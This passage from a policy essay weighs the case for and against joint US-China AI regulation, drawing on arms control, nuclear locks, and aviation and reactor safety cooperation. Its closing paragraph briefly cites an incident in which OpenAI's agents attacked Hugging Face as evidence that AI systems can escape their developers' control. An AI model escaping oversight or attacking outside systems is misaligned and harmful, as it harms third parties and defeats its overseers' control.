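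### Would joint rules cost the United States its lead?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue against AI arms control in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg has founded several semiconductor companies. They say China is behind in large general-purpose models and in the hardware that runs them, so slowing everyone down would help China catch up. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and deny China the technology.

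If the United States and China both had to test each new AI model for an extra month, a country that was six months ahead would stay six months ahead, unless its rival skipped the tests or could use the month to copy what the leader had already released. The objection that joint regulation would shrink the US lead therefore depends heavily on whether China would comply.

Many rules on deployed AI would not slow research. A rule that robotaxis must clear the road after losing their connection, for example, does not limit which models a laboratory can train. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent similarly said that requiring a human in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition", The Straits Times reported. He still wanted American laboratories to keep their lead, which he saw as the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

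The objection is stronger for weapons. If American drones were better at finding targets under jamming, a ban on that ability would remove that advantage. Chris McGuire notes that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives it little reason to accept a limit that preserves the gap.

### Would China comply?

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign an agreement in order to cheat. They argue that American courts and agencies enforce treaties, while the Chinese Communist Party can excuse its own organisations from them. They compare this with the Versailles Treaty of 1919, when the other parties knew that Germany was violating the treaty but did too little to stop it. They also point to Soviet violations during the Cold War.

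Rivals cheated in these cases, but agreements are not always useless. The Soviet Union destroyed the missiles covered by the INF Treaty, although the United States accused Russia in 2014 of breaking it. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology*, an article in the American foreign policy journal *Orbis*, defends even the badly violated ban on biological weapons. It argues that the ban probably reduced the weapons' influence, since only Syria had recently claimed to have them and scientists could not admit to working on them. But biological weapons are hard to use without harming one's own side, so some governments might have avoided them even without a ban.

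China's record on nuclear rules is mixed. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) writes that China came to support international rules against the spread of nuclear weapons after some troubling early dealings with Pakistan. He also thinks its weapons scientists accepted the end of nuclear testing more readily than their American and Russian counterparts. American officials now accuse China of very small secret tests, a claim Hecker treats as unconfirmed. He once directed Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, and took part in much of the cooperation he describes, so he knows it more directly than most critics but also has a stake in defending it.

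Dodge and Hochberg are therefore right to distrust a promise that China could break secretly for a large gain. Their argument is much weaker against a rule that China would want for its own safety, such as a requirement for failsafes on the grid.

### What safety talks can give away

Joint work on safety can help a rival build better AI. For example, developers train chatbots partly by having people rate their answers, which makes the models safer but also more useful. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four risks: cooperation could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help one rival more than the other, expose secrets, or give a partner an opening to do harm.

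| Area | Main concern | Their judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | A partner could study sensitive hardware, or hide a flaw that lets it fake compliance | Less difficult |
| Shared protocols, such as a definition of an AI incident | A country could steer the rules to favour its own companies | Less difficult |
| Shared tools and computing | A partner could plant a back door or use them for weapons | More difficult |
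| Tests of dangerous abilities | Tests involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons could reveal secrets | More difficult |

These are researchers' judgments rather than measurements, and they don't cover equipment in use, only research, but they suggest how to limit what a rival learns. The Open Skies Treaty let countries fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. A shared test for driverless cars could likewise specify what the car must do in heavy rain without requiring its maker to disclose how the software recognises a cyclist.

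Refusing all talks would not keep American knowledge in the United States. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate on AI more than researchers from any other pair of countries. Since 2017, China has been the most common foreign partner for American researchers on AI safety, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign co-author.

### Companies and other countries

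Private companies drive most advances in AI, and Kissinger and Allison warned that competing firms would give too little weight to national interests. An agreement between governments would bind these firms only through domestic law. Such laws are easier to apply to AI in use than to research, because a robotaxi needs a permit and a power company operates at known sites. Software that anyone can download is harder to control, and a company could move a risky service to a country with weaker rules.

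Other governments are a bigger problem for military rules. If the United States and China gave up autonomous drones and Russia did not, both would be worse off against Russia. The two-player example leaves out this disadvantage. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* therefore responds to Kissinger and Allison by proposing a broader coalition. The proposal would expand the Australia Group, whose members coordinate controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, to cover AI tools that could help someone make them. But China does not belong to the group, so the coalition would include many smaller AI producers without one of the two largest.

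Smaller countries may also object to two powers making rules for everyone. The United States and the Soviet Union led the drafting of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let five states keep nuclear weapons while the others promised not to acquire them. Kissinger and Allison call the resulting system perhaps the most consequential result of arms control. China was one of the five, but it long criticised the treaty as discriminatory and did not join until 1992.

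An agreement that limits only American and Chinese conduct avoids most of this problem. Brazil has no reason to object if the two navies keep their autonomous vessels apart, but it would have a good reason if the two governments decided together which driverless cars Brazilians could buy.

### Deals that politics can undo

A change of government can end an agreement that works. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, lists recent failures. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, and withdrew from the treaty banning nuclear tests, which the United States had never ratified. New START expired in 2026.

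The cooperation Hecker describes ended in a similar way. In the 1990s American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together on protecting nuclear materials, not on weapon designs. They stopped cooperating after the congressional Cox Report accused China in 1999 of stealing American nuclear secrets. The United States lost one of its few ways to learn about the Chinese programme, which continued to advance. Hecker finds a recent congressional report, *Containment Breach*, alarmingly similar to the Cox Report.

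Governments can protect a joint rule by writing it into domestic law. China's standard for automated driving will apply from July 2027 even if the United States never adopts the UN regulation that China helped to write. But domestic law would not protect a weapons limit that one side resents.

### China's objections

Chinese officials' most persistent complaint is about American export controls. The United States asks for cooperation on safety while denying China the best chips, and it tightened those controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and Bessent thought China's own chips were probably many years behind. Bucknall and colleagues note that the United States designed its semiconductor controls explicitly to protect its advantage in AI. A Chinese official who reads Dodge and Hochberg's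 advice to deny China technology "as broadly as possible" has reason to wonder whether safety rules serve the same purpose.

An American negotiator could answer that the export controls exist because the same chips can serve the Chinese military, and that a boiler failsafe doesn't need an advanced chip. This answer works for simple safeguards, but not for every rule. If a joint standard required a billion kilometres of simulated driving before each software update, a Chinese company with a quarter of its American competitor's computing power would need four times as long. The standard could avoid this by specifying what a car must be able to do and letting each company choose how to prove it.

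China also objects to equal limits on countries with unequal forces. When it rejected three-way nuclear talks with the United States and Russia in 2026, it argued that "one should not ask the restrained to do more". Hecker puts China's arsenal at about 600 weapons, compared with roughly 5,200 for the United States. A freeze at those numbers would preserve an American advantage of nearly nine to one. A freeze on military AI could similarly preserve the lead of whichever country had deployed more of it.

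This objection is stronger in some fields than in others. A rule requiring autonomous ships to keep a safe distance applies equally to a fleet of ten and a fleet of 1,000, so China would lose nothing by starting with fewer ships. In some civilian industries, China is ahead. Hecker reports that it is building as much nuclear power capacity as the rest of the world combined, and it also leads in solar inverters. If countries that are behind deserve more freedom, the United States could claim it in these industries.

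Beijing also has reason to doubt that an American promise will survive the next election. In 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear deal, to which China was a party, although international inspectors had found Iran in compliance. Bessent's assurance that Washington wants to "de-risk, not to decouple", quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), does not bind his successors. China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and says all countries should have a voice in AI governance. Such a body would answer the complaint that two powers would be ruling the rest, but it would also give Beijing more influence. The Trump administration rejects global regulation of AI.

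### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is an electronic lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the United States shared basic designs for these locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. The United States wanted to make Soviet weapons safer for Americans, and both countries gained from preventing an accidental or unauthorised launch. The early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

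Engineers can also explain some AI safeguards, such as a separate controller that shuts a valve at a fixed pressure, without revealing anything about the AI being restrained. But better methods for making an AI follow instructions also make it a better weapon or product, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. An army can also remove a software lock with an update. Even the nuclear locks gave some military advantage, since commanders can spread weapons among more units if nobody can fire them without a code.

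### Learning to fly safely

American help with Chinese aviation went much further. Chinese airlines had a series of fatal crashes between 1990 and 2002, when rules had not kept pace with the industry's growth. The Marron Institute at New York University attributes the later improvement in safety to copying and enforcing good foreign rules. In one joint project, Boeing, United Airlines and the FAA helped China improve its programme for examiners who test pilots' skills in simulators (Boeing, 2000). Newer aircraft probably helped too, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from American advice.

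The two governments formalized the relationship in an aviation safety agreement, published as the FAA's *China BASA*, which commits them to cooperate in "sustaining an equivalent level of safety". The help eventually went both ways. In March 2019, after two fatal crashes in other countries, China grounded Boeing's 737 MAX two days before the FAA did.

Selling aircraft was a large part of the motive for US-China cooperation on aviation safety. AmCham China's *U.S.-China Aviation Cooperation Program* describes a body, founded in 2004 and co-chaired by the FAA and Boeing, that promotes trade as well as safety. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA opens China office to foster cooperation* reported that a new FAA office in Shanghai would probably increase American sales. American AI companies have much less to sell in China, partly because both governments restrict the trade.

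Aviation also had proven rules to copy and crashes that everyone can count, but there are no equally proven rules for learned software in a power grid, and a company can hide many of the software's failures. Cooperation became harder even in aviation once China began to compete. Caixin Global's *China, U.S. Agree on Standards for Aviation Design* (2017) reports an agreement that let each regulator apply for approval of all kinds of aviation products. An analyst expected it to help the C919, China's rival to Boeing's and Airbus's narrow-body jets, but the FAA had still not certified the aircraft by 2025.

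### Safer reactors and better laboratories

Hecker credits cooperation with the United States for much of China's modern nuclear regulatory system. American regulators promoted work on power plant safety, and American specialists helped China guard its nuclear materials better. The civilian work continued after the Cox Report, and a Stanford programme brought together specialists from the two countries from 2014 to 2022 to discuss dangers such as nuclear terrorism.

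New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* is much less favourable. It says the Chinese nuclear industry grew partly by systematically acquiring foreign technology, and that officials put expansion ahead of safety until regulators could not keep up. Both accounts can be partly true, since a country can build a competent regulator and then expand its nuclear industry faster than the regulator can oversee it.

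Hecker's own history also points to a risk of cooperation. He argues that Chinese weapons scientists wanted to learn how American laboratories worked more than they wanted particular secrets. They later rebuilt their own weapons establishment along similar lines. Keeping designs secret would therefore not have prevented the most valuable transfer of knowledge. Hecker still thinks the exchanges were right, because they improved the security of nuclear materials and China could have advanced on its own.

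A nuclear plant is also easier to supervise than AI. It is large, it has a known operator, and a bad accident can spread radiation across a border, so its neighbours have an interest in its safety. A company can install a learned controller in thousands of small plants without anyone abroad noticing. The United States was also far ahead of China when it began to help with reactors, and it feared competition less. With AI, each government now expects the other to use what it learns.

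### When each argument is strongest

The case for joint regulation is strongest when an accident would hurt the country that caused it and the safeguard gives away little useful knowledge. Sharing reports of driverless-car crashes meets both conditions. China would not need American chips to write the reports, and neither country would gain a military advantage by refusing to share them.

American opponents of joint regulation have the strongest case when a country could gain a large advantage quickly and in secret. The payoff example assumes that the rival can respond in time, but it could not if the other side's army changed its drones' software just before an attack. China's objections are strongest when a rule would preserve an American advantage or require computing power that the United States withholds.

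Targeting software is harder to classify because neither government knows whether the payoff from deploying it alone would be 3 or 5. Reports that autonomy makes drones far more likely to hit their targets raise the estimate, while incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face lower it by showing that a system can escape its developers' control. Each government sees its own tests and accidents but few of its rival's, so the two could reach different estimates even if they wanted the same thing.
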